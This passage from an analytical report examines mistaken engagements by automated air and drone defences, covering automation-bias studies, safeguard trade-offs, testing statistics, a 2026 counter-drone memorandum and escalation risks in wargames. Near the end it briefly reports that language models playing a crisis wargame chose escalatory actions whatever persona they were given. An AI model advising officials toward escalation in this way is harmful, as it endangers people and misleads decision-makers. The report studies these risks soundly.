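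These percentages include changes that may have corrected a mistake, so they are not error rates. They also understate how readily people deferred to the adviser. Because half of the recommendations were wrong at random, about half would have contradicted the respondent's first answer. If people seldom changed an answer that the adviser had supported, they deferred in roughly 46% of the disagreements. Respondents averaged 2.65 out of 5 in practice, and guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser described as well tested, so much of the apparent automation bias may have been sensible.

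Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of the rounds with advice, and the civilians in 23%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 6.5% and 11.6%, apparently on a different basis, but the ratio is similar.) The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, while the civilians did so at almost the same rate for both. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference to either group.

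The researchers think military education may explain the cadets' better judgement, though they say they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians, and people who are usually right have less reason to change their minds. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when they had more experience of AI, and the civilians came from nine countries.

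*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, tested Israeli military personnel with a close replica of a military targeting aid and found more aversion to the software than bias towards it. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) puts the number of participants at 2,015. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

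The Israeli result counts against the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. But soldiers who approve fewer of the software's proposals may not be better at telling good targets from bad. They may be rejecting correct and wrong proposals alike, and a detailed explanation may make them approve more of both. The choice is also different for a crew under attack, who may die if they refuse to fire.

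Evidence from medicine is less reassuring about experienced people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

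A real product would probably make fewer errors than that, but its greater accuracy may not help users catch the errors that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

### How well do survey respondents represent crews?

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of civilians by arguing that fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft in real life, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. The West Point study weakens this defence because the cadets differed from the civilians in how often they changed their answers and in what persuaded them to.

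Cadets aren't trained missile crews either. Their survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to produce the boredom of a long watch or the loss of skill over months, and nobody's life depended on the answers. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* is closer to a real watch in one respect, because it tested tired people. Participants searched for undersea threats with and without software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their performance when they were alert. When tired, they became more confident in their false alarms, which could weaken any safeguard that relies on operators to say when they are unsure.

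The surveys are still useful for showing what makes people trust advice, such as a claim that the adviser is well tested. But they don't measure how often a tired crew would catch a wrong track. Measuring that would require trials with real crews, on their own equipment, over whole shifts.

### People also fire at the wrong target

A supervisor can add errors as well as remove them. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988 although the ship's computer system, Aegis, had correctly recorded that it was climbing. Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion and write that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. This overstates the case, since military aircraft also used the radio reply that Aegis recorded. The crew seem to have misread or overlooked the data more than they rejected it.

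In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made in August 2009 while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers.

Ramos thinks that software might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but that a person should still make the decision, because close combat on the ground requires judgement that machines lack. Yet human judgement failed in his own case. His essay candidly describes how confident a person can be when every report agrees, but it is one man's memory of one night and day, so it can't show whether people or machines make more mistakes. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude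 or on the open ocean, where he thinks objects are easy to tell apart. But air defences have shot down airliners and friendly jets, which suggests that identifying aircraft is harder than he thinks.

Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised human who perceives accurately and reasons well. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula goes further and argues that well-designed autonomous weapons used by experienced operators can make the use of force more ethical. Their case is plausible for tasks such as reading an altitude, which a computer does quickly and without fear. It is weaker when the computer's data are wrong, as they were when Patriot tracked a missile that did not exist.

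To test the claim that more automation would reduce mistakes, a trial would have to measure the false-alarm and miss rates of the machine alone, the crew alone, and both together on the same tracks. The tracks would need to include a realistic share of attackers and some friendly aircraft with broken transponders. The trial would also have to count how often supervisors veto correct shots.

The share of attackers can decide the answer. Take the earlier example of software that flags 99% of hostile tracks and 1% of harmless ones, and add a supervisor who vetoes 60% of the wrong alarms and 2% of the right ones. (These percentages are only illustrative.)

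| | 10 hostile tracks in 1,000 | 500 hostile tracks in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 9.9 | 495 |
| False alarms | 9.9 | 5 |
| Mistaken engagements the supervisor prevents | 5.9 | 3 |
| Attackers the supervisor lets through | 0.2 | 9.9 |

In quiet airspace, the supervisor prevents about 30 mistaken engagements for each attacker who gets through. In the heavy attack, more than three attackers get through for each mistaken engagement prevented. The second column probably overstates the supervisor's performance, because the supervisor would have far less time for each of 500 alarms than for each of 20.

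### Approval, veto or limits set in advance

Armed forces can keep a person in control by requiring their approval before each shot, giving them a short time to veto it, or setting limits beforehand on what the weapon may attack, where and for how long.

| | Approval before each shot | Veto during a short delay | Limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Patriot in semi-automatic mode | Patriot in automatic mode | Trophy |
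| If the person does nothing | The weapon holds fire | The weapon fires | The weapon fires at anything within the limits |
| When the person has to judge | Before each launch | In the seconds before each launch | Before the weapon is switched on |
| Likely failure under pressure | Attackers get through, or the person approves without checking | Mistaken shots go ahead | Something harmless enters that nobody expected |

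Approval and veto can look almost the same on a screen, but they have opposite results when an operator doesn't respond. Suppose an operator is too busy to respond to 30% of alarms. If the weapon needs approval, 30% of the attackers it detects get through. If the operator has only a veto, the weapon fires at all of those attackers, but also at the 30% of false alarms that the operator didn't get to. A veto therefore suits a heavy attack in airspace that friendly aircraft have left, while approval suits a quiet day near an airport. Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight, but only if they realise within seconds that the target is wrong.

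Setting limits in advance lets people use their judgement when they have time for it. A US Army War College (2026) monograph urges the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole process of an engagement, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after switching on an autonomous weapon. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly describes operators who choose beforehand the set of targets and the "kill box", the area in which the weapon may attack.

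But limits set in advance are only as good as the knowledge used to set them, and they don't change when an airliner takes off late or a friendly jet returns by another route. A Tornado returning to base met the Patriot software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which were limits of this kind.

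## Which safeguards lower the risk, and what do they cost the defence?

Most safeguards against mistaken engagements also prevent some correct ones. Better identification is the main exception because it can reduce both false alarms and misses, although it has its own weaknesses.

### Limits on targets, area and time

A short list of permitted targets keeps a weapon from firing at whole classes of object. Centurion, the land version of the Phalanx gun, engages only incoming projectiles, so it does not target light aircraft overhead. The limit fails when a harmless object's measurements match those of a permitted target, as the Tornado's did. The narrower criteria that the British board wanted weaken the defence very little unless the enemy has a type of missile missing from the intelligence, which the weapon then does not engage.

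Limits on area and time reduce the number of harmless objects a weapon encounters. Suppose a turret fires automatically only in a 90-degree sector and only during the four hours when raids usually come. If harmless traffic is spread evenly, the turret encounters one twenty-fourth of the traffic it would if it covered the full circle all day. But an enemy who notices the pattern can attack from another direction or at another hour.

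Commanders may also decide that a limit weakens the defence too much. *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations* (Smith, 2026) describes January 2026 guidance that removed limits tied to the boundaries of American bases. Crews can now stop a drone further from what it threatens, but this means acting over land where they know less about who is flying and who is underneath.

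### Firing restrictions and flight corridors

In a protected corridor, crews do not fire on aircraft that follow an agreed route. This helps pilots only if the battery has the current route and its crew respects it. Iran Air Flight 655 was inside its corridor when the USS Vincennes shot it down.

A corridor also gives an attacker a protected approach, and the faster the attacker, the less time the crew has to fire. If the corridor ends 10 km from an airfield and the crew may fire only at objects that have left it, the crew has 200 seconds to stop a drone flying at 50 metres per second, but only 33 seconds to stop a missile flying at 300 metres per second. Commanders can move the corridor every day so that the enemy can't rely on it, but then every pilot and battery has to receive each change.

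Governments can instead close the airspace to civilian traffic, which leaves the defence free to fire but disrupts travel. In February 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) briefly closed El Paso's airspace over the use of an anti-drone laser, which led to cancelled flights in a city of nearly 700,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). Closing the airspace also doesn't protect friendly military aircraft, which keep flying.

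### Better identification and shared tracks

More reliable IFF keeps crews from treating friendly aircraft as unknown. The extra IFF checks and cockpit warnings that a British commander recommended after the loss of the Tornado would not weaken the defence. But a transponder's reply can help an enemy locate the aircraft, so pilots may switch the transponder off over hostile territory and forget to switch it on again. An enemy who obtains valid codes can also pass as a friend.

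When units share tracks, one that recognises an aircraft can tell those that don't. This might have prevented the mistake near Fort Hancock, Texas, where the military shot down a US border agency drone. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, has since licensed common command software so that different organisations see the same picture, according to Air University's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months With Accelerated Delivery*.

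The shared picture can also spread a mistake. If one unit labels an airliner hostile, the label appears on every screen, and a crew may mistake it for independent confirmation. Crews can avoid this error more easily if the display shows which unit made the identification, when, and from which sensor.

### Agreement between independent sensors

Requiring two sensors to agree prevents a fault in one from causing a shot by itself. Suppose each sensor flags 95% of attackers and 1% of harmless objects, and their errors are independent.

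| Rule for firing | Attackers flagged | Harmless objects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95% | 1% |
| Both of two sensors | 90.3% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three sensors | 99.3% | 0.03% |

Requiring two sensors to agree cuts false alarms a hundredfold but nearly doubles misses, and an enemy can get through by fooling only one of them. Requiring any two of three sensors to agree produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses than a single sensor, but it needs more equipment.

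These gains depend on the sensors failing independently. If a shared fault makes all the sensors wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless objects, adding more sensors cannot bring the false-alarm rate below 0.5%. A camera and a radar usually fail in different ways, but two displays fed by the same radar will both show that radar's errors.

Waiting for the second sensor also takes time. If a radar detects a 50-metre-per-second drone at 20 km and a camera can identify it only at 3 km, the crew waits for 340 of the 400 seconds the drone takes to arrive.

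### Refusing to fire when uncertain

A system can hold fire unless the evidence passes a stricter engagement threshold. For example, 40 attack drones and 200 harmless objects might approach a base in one night.

| | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers engaged | 38 | 34 |
| Attackers not engaged | 2 | 6 |
| Harmless objects engaged | 2 | 1 |

The stricter threshold prevents one mistaken shot but leaves four more attackers unopposed. If interceptors succeed 80% of the time, about three more attackers get through. The stricter threshold is therefore the worse choice if the harmless object is a friendly quadcopter, but probably the better one if it is an airliner.

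In a quiet year, the same base might face one attacker and 20,000 harmless objects. At the same error rates, the stricter threshold prevents 100 mistaken shots but reduces the chance of engaging the attacker from 95% to 85%. A single fixed threshold therefore suits neither case well. The base could change the threshold with the level of threat, or require stronger evidence before engaging anything large enough to carry a person.

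Most drones over the United States pose little threat of attack. FPRI's *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2025) notes that an intruder in restricted airspace is quite often a hobbyist who has flown too close. Near the Mexican border, many drones belong to smugglers, who use them to carry drugs or watch patrols rather than to attack.

A stricter threshold gives little protection when a system misclassifies a target with high confidence. The computer that classified the Tornado as a missile had matched it to all the criteria, so requiring a closer match might not have changed the result.

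### Safe behaviour when communications fail

A weapon that loses contact with headquarters may fire because of an outdated flight plan or a cancelled order. Designers can prevent this by making it hold fire until the link returns, but an enemy can then disable the defence by jamming the link. A compromise is to let the weapon keep firing at shells and rockets, which are hard to mistake for airliners, but not at anything slower.

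The safeguard works only if the machine detects the failure. A frozen display can look just like a live one showing no activity, so the software needs to check how old each message is.

Jamming also gives armed forces a reason to drop this safeguard. Gaur reports in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* that militaries are responding with drones that can select targets without a radio link, but nobody can correct such a drone once the link has failed.

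### Self-destruction and recall

Self-destruction limits the harm from a shot that misses, and recall can prevent a hit after a mistaken launch. Both require the operator to recognise the error very quickly. A missile averaging 700 metres per second reaches an aircraft 10 km away in about 14 seconds, so an operator who takes 10 seconds to realise the mistake has about 4 seconds left to get an abort order to the missile.

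Even a successful abort drops fragments, and possibly unburnt fuel, on whatever is below. If the target was hostile after all, the defence has lost an interceptor and the time to fire another. An enemy who could imitate the abort signal could destroy interceptors in flight, so designers have to encrypt the signal. Automatic self-destruction on a timer needs no signal, but a short timer prevents an interceptor drone from pursuing a distant target.

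### Jamming and capture instead of explosives

Jamming and spoofing can stop a drone without an explosion. Other systems catch drones in nets or take over their controls. These methods reduce the danger from blast and bullets, and defenders can return a captured drone if it turns out to be friendly. The electronic methods work poorly against a drone that needs no radio link, and nets have a short range.

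Jamming can stop a drone's signal without controlling where the drone ends up. It can push the drone off course or make it hover, land or fly home, according to TechRadar's *NATO jammers will block out GPS for miles around*. A drone carrying explosives is dangerous in all of these cases, except perhaps when it flies home.

Jamming also affects everyone else who uses the same signals. NATO plans to buy portable kits, mainly for training, that can block satellite navigation within a radius of 500 metres to 11 km. Suppliers must predict how far the interference extends at heights up to 10,000 feet, so that planners can keep it away from civilian aircraft.

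Interference from larger jamming networks is harder to contain. Ivo Müürsepp, a lecturer at Tallinn University of Technology, attributes GPS interference around Estonia to Russian jammers that mainly protect strategic sites from drones. In the worst-affected areas near Russia's borders, more than 10% of passing aircraft detect interference within a day, according to ERR News' *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability*.

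A fatal crash in New Mexico on 14 May 2026 shows both the hazard of jamming and how hard it is to assess. WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane’s GPS system before it crashed* (2026) reports that planned military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS before the plane hit a mountainside, killing four people. The FAA had warned pilots about the jamming. A controller had the jamming paused, then let it resume after the pilots said they could see the airport and would land by sight. Investigators have not determined the cause, and aviation experts said that losing GPS alone should not bring down an aircraft.

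### What a clean test record proves

Safeguards need testing, but a record without failures proves less than it seems to. If a system makes a mistake with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly

*p* = 3 / *n*.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on a system's failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 at that confidence level, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total. At 20 live trials every working day, 30,000 trials take about six years.

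Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a system used as widely as Patriot was in Iraq. It would mean 300 wrong classifications in three million observations of friendly aircraft.

The trials must also resemble real use and differ from one another. Flying the same drone past the same radar on 30,000 clear days gives little evidence of how the system will perform in fog or with a broken transponder. Simulation can provide enough trials cheaply, but it tests the system only against conditions the simulation's programmers modelled. If they left out garbled IFF replies, the system can pass every simulated trial and still fail the first time it receives one. Simulation is therefore more useful for finding faults, or for testing variations on conditions already checked in live trials, than for proving a very low error rate.

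The rule of three also assumes that future cases come from the same mix as the trials, which is no longer true once an enemy introduces a new decoy.

Software updates change the system itself. If the maker issues one every month, about 420 live trials fit between updates at the pace above, enough to show a failure rate below about 1 in 140. Engineers can carry over older evidence if they can show that an update did not affect how the system identifies targets. This is easier when an update changes a speed limit than when it changes image-recognition software, because retraining the software on one type of drone may change how it labels others.

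### Three kinds of risk

How much testing a defensive system needs depends partly on what would happen without it. In their August 2026 paper, Braun and colleagues, engineers who work on automated driving, compare deploying a missile battery with not deploying it, and distinguish three kinds of risk.

| Risk | Battery deployed | Battery not deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended harm caused by the system | Debris or an uncommanded launch may hurt civilians | Accidents in storage, transport or maintenance |
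| Intended harm caused by the system | The missile destroys the attacker | None |
| Harm from outside threats | Lower, though the battery may itself become a target | The attack goes ahead unopposed |

In civilian engineering, less risk is generally better, but reducing intended harm would defeat the battery's purpose. The paper therefore leaves intended harm to military decisions and the laws of war, and safety work concentrates on unintended harm. According to the paper, this work conflicts with the battery's performance because both compete for limited design resources such as weight and space. For example, a heavier safety mechanism may leave a missile with less fuel and a shorter range.

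The comparison is useful because it includes the people left unprotected when there is no defence. It also explains why the same battery may be acceptable in war but not in peace. However, development can take decades, so designers may not know whether the weapon will be used in war or in peace.

The paper offers no numbers or tested method for weighing the risks. Its examples of unintended harm are mostly debris, stray missiles and accidental launches, and it gives little attention to accidents in which crews deliberately fired at a misidentified aircraft. Those accidents are also unintended harm, but preventing malfunctions would not have stopped them because the weapon did what its crew wanted. The paper also argues that its balance does not unfairly shift risk between groups, because it compares benefit and collateral damage within the same scenario. That does not follow if the battery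 protects a government building and the debris lands on a suburb.

### The September 2026 counter-drone memorandum

On 28 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems. It covers jammers and sensors as well as weapons, whether or not they fire by themselves. ExecutiveGov lists its main instructions:

- Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force.
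- Approvers must use test results and clearances from other parts of the government when commanders face the same threat. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, units can get an interim or conditional approval and start using the system while longer-term paperwork continues.
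- Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the necessary information.

If an approver doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. The department's announcement, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, adds that the memorandum does not change the rules for operational use or authorise compromises to safety.

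A corrected version of the guidance, dated 5 November, kept this approach. It removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to provide legal support and help coordinate a review before fielding, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Units now send completed legal reviews to the department's main legal office through the task force's legal adviser. Under the corrected version, officials are to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction". The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change.

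There is a good case for faster review where reviewers would only repeat one another's work. Reviewing the same system again for the same use adds little evidence, and troops may have no defence while they wait. Drone designs also change quickly, so a defence may be outdated by the time a slow review approves it. The task force's spokesman told Vincent, in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (2026), that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

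How much a delay matters depends on how often attacks come. A three-month delay has about a 5% chance of coinciding with an attack at a base that expects one every five years, but it leaves a base under nightly attack to face about 90 raids without the new system. The memorandum mainly concerns protecting sites in the United States, where attacks are rare. The task force's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, warned in November that it is easy "to confuse a sense of vulnerability with a sense of threat" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input*).

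Reusing test results is riskier when the surroundings differ. The task force's spokesman told Vincent that what works in Alaska may not work in Arizona, and that a barracks and an airfield may need different defences. A jammer that passed its tests at a remote barracks could disrupt aircraft at an airfield. Much of the risk therefore depends on how strictly reviewers interpret "the same use" and "a material change", especially after a software update.

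The incentives also favour approval. An official who refuses must sign an explanation, but the department's summary lists no such duty for one who approves. A system that fails once in 200 uses could still gain interim approval by completing a few hundred trials without a failure. A unit that has come to rely on the system may then find it hard to give up when the approval expires.

An agreement that five US departments announced on 9 November provides some outside checking. Vincent (2026) reports in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* that the FAA will assess the safety of proposed counter-drone systems and can restrict airspace if it wants more protection. The departments have not published the agreement itself. MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety* notes that the FAA has already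 completed an assessment of the military's anti-drone laser. An assessment of the danger to aircraft would not necessarily show how often a crew mistakes a friendly drone for a hostile one, as the laser's operators did near Fort Hancock.

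## Can a mistaken engagement start or widen a conflict?

In most of the best-documented mistaken shootdowns of military aircraft, the aircraft belonged to the shooter's own side or an ally, so no enemy had a reason to retaliate. Mistakenly hitting a rival's aircraft, ship or troops is more dangerous because the rival's leaders may think the attack was deliberate. Whether the conflict then grows depends largely on how they respond.

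NDU Press (2023) distinguishes two kinds of unintended escalation. Accidental escalation follows from an event nobody intended, while inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act that the other side unexpectedly finds escalatory. If a missile battery in automatic mode shoots down a neighbour's patrol aircraft without anyone ordering a launch, and fighting follows, the escalation is accidental. If a captain orders the same shot to enforce a no-fly zone, and the neighbour unexpectedly responds with an air raid, the escalation is inadvertent.

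Misidentification doesn't fit either definition neatly, but a mistaken shot ordered by a captain is closer to inadvertent escalation because a person decided to fire. The distinction matters for prevention because a lock on the launcher can stop a launch nobody ordered, but not one that a captain orders based on wrong information.

### From the shot to the reply

The attacked country's leaders first have to establish who fired. When three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, suspicion shifted from a ground battery to an allied pilot within days. Leaders who act on the first suspicion may retaliate against a country that had nothing to do with the loss.

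Leaders also have to judge whether anyone in authority intended the attack. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft without permission from Moscow. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, recounts that President Kennedy held back but said the United States should bomb the island's missile sites if they fired on more planes. Another unauthorised shot could therefore have led to an air attack. With automatic weapons, a malfunction is also a possible explanation. But a state could claim a malfunction to excuse a deliberate attack, so a rival may not believe the claim even when it is true.

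Public pressure to respond depends heavily on whether people died and whether the public knows about the loss. A government can keep quiet about a lost drone more easily than about dead or captured aircrew. Once the loss is public, elected leaders may fear looking weak, and officers may worry that an unanswered attack will invite another.

Finally, the leaders can retaliate at once or wait. Waiting gives investigators time to examine radar recordings and wreckage, but it is risky if the shot was the start of a larger attack.

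### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis explained how a state that arms only to protect itself can make its neighbours less safe. The neighbours can't be sure of its intentions, so they arm too, and the first state may end up less secure than before. Jervis argued that the severity of this dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones.

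| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive and offensive weapons look alike | Most dangerous: peaceful states look like aggressors, and striking first pays | States still alarm one another, but can often protect themselves without threatening much |
| They look different | Aggression is tempting, but a state's purchases give warning of it | Safest: a peaceful state can show its intentions by buying only defences |

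If states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, a peaceful state can show its intentions by not buying offensive weapons. Otherwise, peaceful and aggressive states may buy the same weapons, and each neighbour has to plan for the possibility that the other is aggressive. Jervis noted that even anti-aircraft missiles, which can only hit aircraft that come within range, can support an attack. Egypt's air defences covered its army as it attacked Israeli forces across the Suez Canal in 1973.

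A neighbouring state can usually observe a weapon's design, but not its current task or the purpose behind it, and software makes these harder to see. A satellite can count a battery's launchers, but it can't show the firing mode, which objects the software treats as targets, or what a recent update changed. Mobile launchers can also move between satellite passes.

Laird (2020), in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, argues that fear of a sudden attack at machine speed could push a state to strike first. The comparison used earlier for the engagement threshold shows why. Let W be the loss from starting a needless war and S the extra loss from being hit first. Striking first has the lower expected loss only if the chance that the rival is about to attack exceeds W / (W + S). If W is 300 and S is 100, that chance must exceed 75%. If faster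 weapons raise S to 900, it only has to exceed 25%.

A reliable automatic defence can have the opposite effect. If it cuts S to 20, the threshold rises to about 94%, and its owner can wait. But the rival may fear that the owner could launch a surprise attack and use the same defence to block retaliation, a long-standing objection to missile defence.

Laird gives the example of a future war in the Baltics in which NATO uses autonomous swarms against Russian air defences in Kaliningrad. NATO might intend only to drive out an invading force, but Russia also relies on its air-defence and command networks to protect its nuclear weapons, so it might see the strikes as the start of an attack on those weapons. A mistaken hit on an early-warning radar or aircraft could cause the same alarm.

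### Could opposing machines fight a "flash war"?

A "flash war" is a conflict in which opposing automatic systems respond to each other faster than people can intervene. The phrase recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices sharply down and back up within about half an hour. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists flash wars among the risks that writers attribute to military AI. According to CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity" for the point at which combat outpaces human control, and some Americans call such fighting "hyperwar".

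Laird adds that machines may misread restraint. If a commander reduces attacks to make room for talks, a weapon programmed to exploit every tactical opening could respond by attacking harder.

For a mistaken shot to set off such a war, several conditions must hold together:

| Condition | How far it holds today |
|---|---|
| Both sides have weapons in automatic mode within reach of each other | Many armed forces own such weapons, but crews often require human approval in peacetime |
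| Each side's weapons react to what the other's weapons do | Some do: Phalanx fires at incoming missiles, and the Harpy dives on active radars |
| The automatic reply hits the other side's forces, not just the incoming munition | Rare among defences, which mostly intercept |
| Each shot provokes at least one more on average | No public evidence of this between opposing forces |
| Serious damage occurs before people can stop the exchange | Plausible at short range |

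The fourth condition determines whether an exchange grows or dies out. Let r be the average number of automatic shots that each shot triggers from the other side. If r is below 1, one mistaken shot leads on average to a total of 1 / (1 − r) shots, including the first, which is two shots when r is 0.5. If r is 2, each round of replies has twice as many shots as the round before. If each round took 20 seconds, the two sides would have fired 127 shots after two minutes.

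For two warships with Phalanx guns in automatic mode, r is close to zero. If one ship's gun hits the other ship's helicopter by mistake, the other ship's gun does not return fire, because nothing is flying towards it. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institution, also considers escalation less of a concern with air defences than with offensive systems, although it notes the danger that air defences could shoot down an airliner.

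The Harpy comes closer to creating a loop. One Harpy dives on a radar, an automatic battery fires at it, and another Harpy dives on the radar that guided the shot. But this can happen only if one side has already sent Harpies to hunt the other's radars, which is itself an attack. For a defensive error to start a flash war, offensive weapons would need standing permission to retaliate without human approval. No public evidence shows that any government has given its conventional forces such permission in peacetime. A slower sequence is more likely, in which people respond to a machine's first shot by hurriedly ordering further attacks.

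### What happened in the wargames

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which China faced the United States and its allies in East Asia, with many autonomous systems on both sides. RAND concluded that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the moves suggests that misunderstanding mattered at least as much. The United States and Japan held an exercise with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. After the blockade failed, China sank an uncrewed cargo ship and shot down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China retaliated with a missile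 attack on their fleets, and the allies withdrew.

That sequence included no mistaken defensive shot. Players did use autonomous settings to show resolve, but this signal is doubtful outside a game because a rival can't see the setting unless someone announces it. RAND thought escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines were exposed to the danger, as was mostly the case for the American and Japanese forces. China relied more on machine decisions while keeping people aboard its vessels. The game can suggest how a crisis might grow, but because it was a single game with no comparison group, it can't show how much autonomy contributed.

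Lin-Greenberg compared responses to the loss of a drone and the loss of a crewed aircraft. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each acting as an American planning cell with 30 minutes to recommend a response. In every game, the fictional country of Katunia used a surface-to-air missile to shoot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three that it was an MC-12 whose four crew members had died.

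All three teams that had lost a crew proposed a military strike, while none of the four drone teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the strike proposals came from exactly those three teams. The drone teams joked about the loss, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still wanted to deter another attack, and proposed protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. The teams that had lost a crew also tried to limit escalation, for example by choosing targets where few people were likely to die.

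Lin-Greenberg then gave 158 American officers a similar scenario and asked them to choose a response on a scale from no action to a limited airstrike. They chose stronger responses for a crewed aircraft than for an uncrewed one even when the pilot survived, so deaths alone don't explain the difference.

Both experiments tested reactions to a hostile act. Participants were not told that the shot might have been an error, and neither experiment varied whether a person or a machine had fired. The participants were American military personnel, not the political leaders who would make the final decision.

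Drones can lead to more retaliation overall even if each loss is less likely to provoke it. Lin-Greenberg argues, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, that drones lead to more frequent but generally less intense confrontations because leaders risk no crews. UNIDIR (2023) warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force. Suppose losing a drone is a fifth as likely to bring a retaliatory strike as losing a crew. If a government sends drones ten times as often as it would have sent crews, and rivals shoot down the same share, there will be twice as many retaliatory strikes.

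*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of a mistaken autonomous engagement. In it, 48 teams made up of 214 national security experts advised the American president in a simulated crisis near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia, a force of civilian-looking vessels.

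The weapon's stated accuracy and its crew's training had no detectable effect on the rules that teams recommended. After the misfire, the teams' choices depended on whether China seemed to want escalation or the status quo. Of the teams that had chosen aggressive actions before the misfire, 94% chose them again afterwards. Of those that had chosen de-escalatory actions, 65% chose aggressive ones afterwards. Even the side that made the mistake may therefore add to the crisis, perhaps because it expects retaliation. But the game had no Chinese players, so it can't show whether China would have accepted that the deaths were an error.

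Lamparth and colleagues also had language models play the game, to test software that might advise officials. The models' choices didn't change significantly when the researchers described all the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths". In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) cut one small model's average escalation score by 57% by asking it to consider de-escalation before it acted. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) say that the cause of escalation in such games is still unknown. These results are relevant to the advice leaders might receive after a shootdown, but they don't show how defensive weapons would behave, because the software in those weapons doesn't choose between negotiation and war.

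### Encounters that did not lead to war

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone worth about $130 million. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump suggested someone in Iran had made a mistake, and said it would have made "a big, big difference" if anyone had been aboard. He said he had called off an airstrike ten minutes before it was due, because an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

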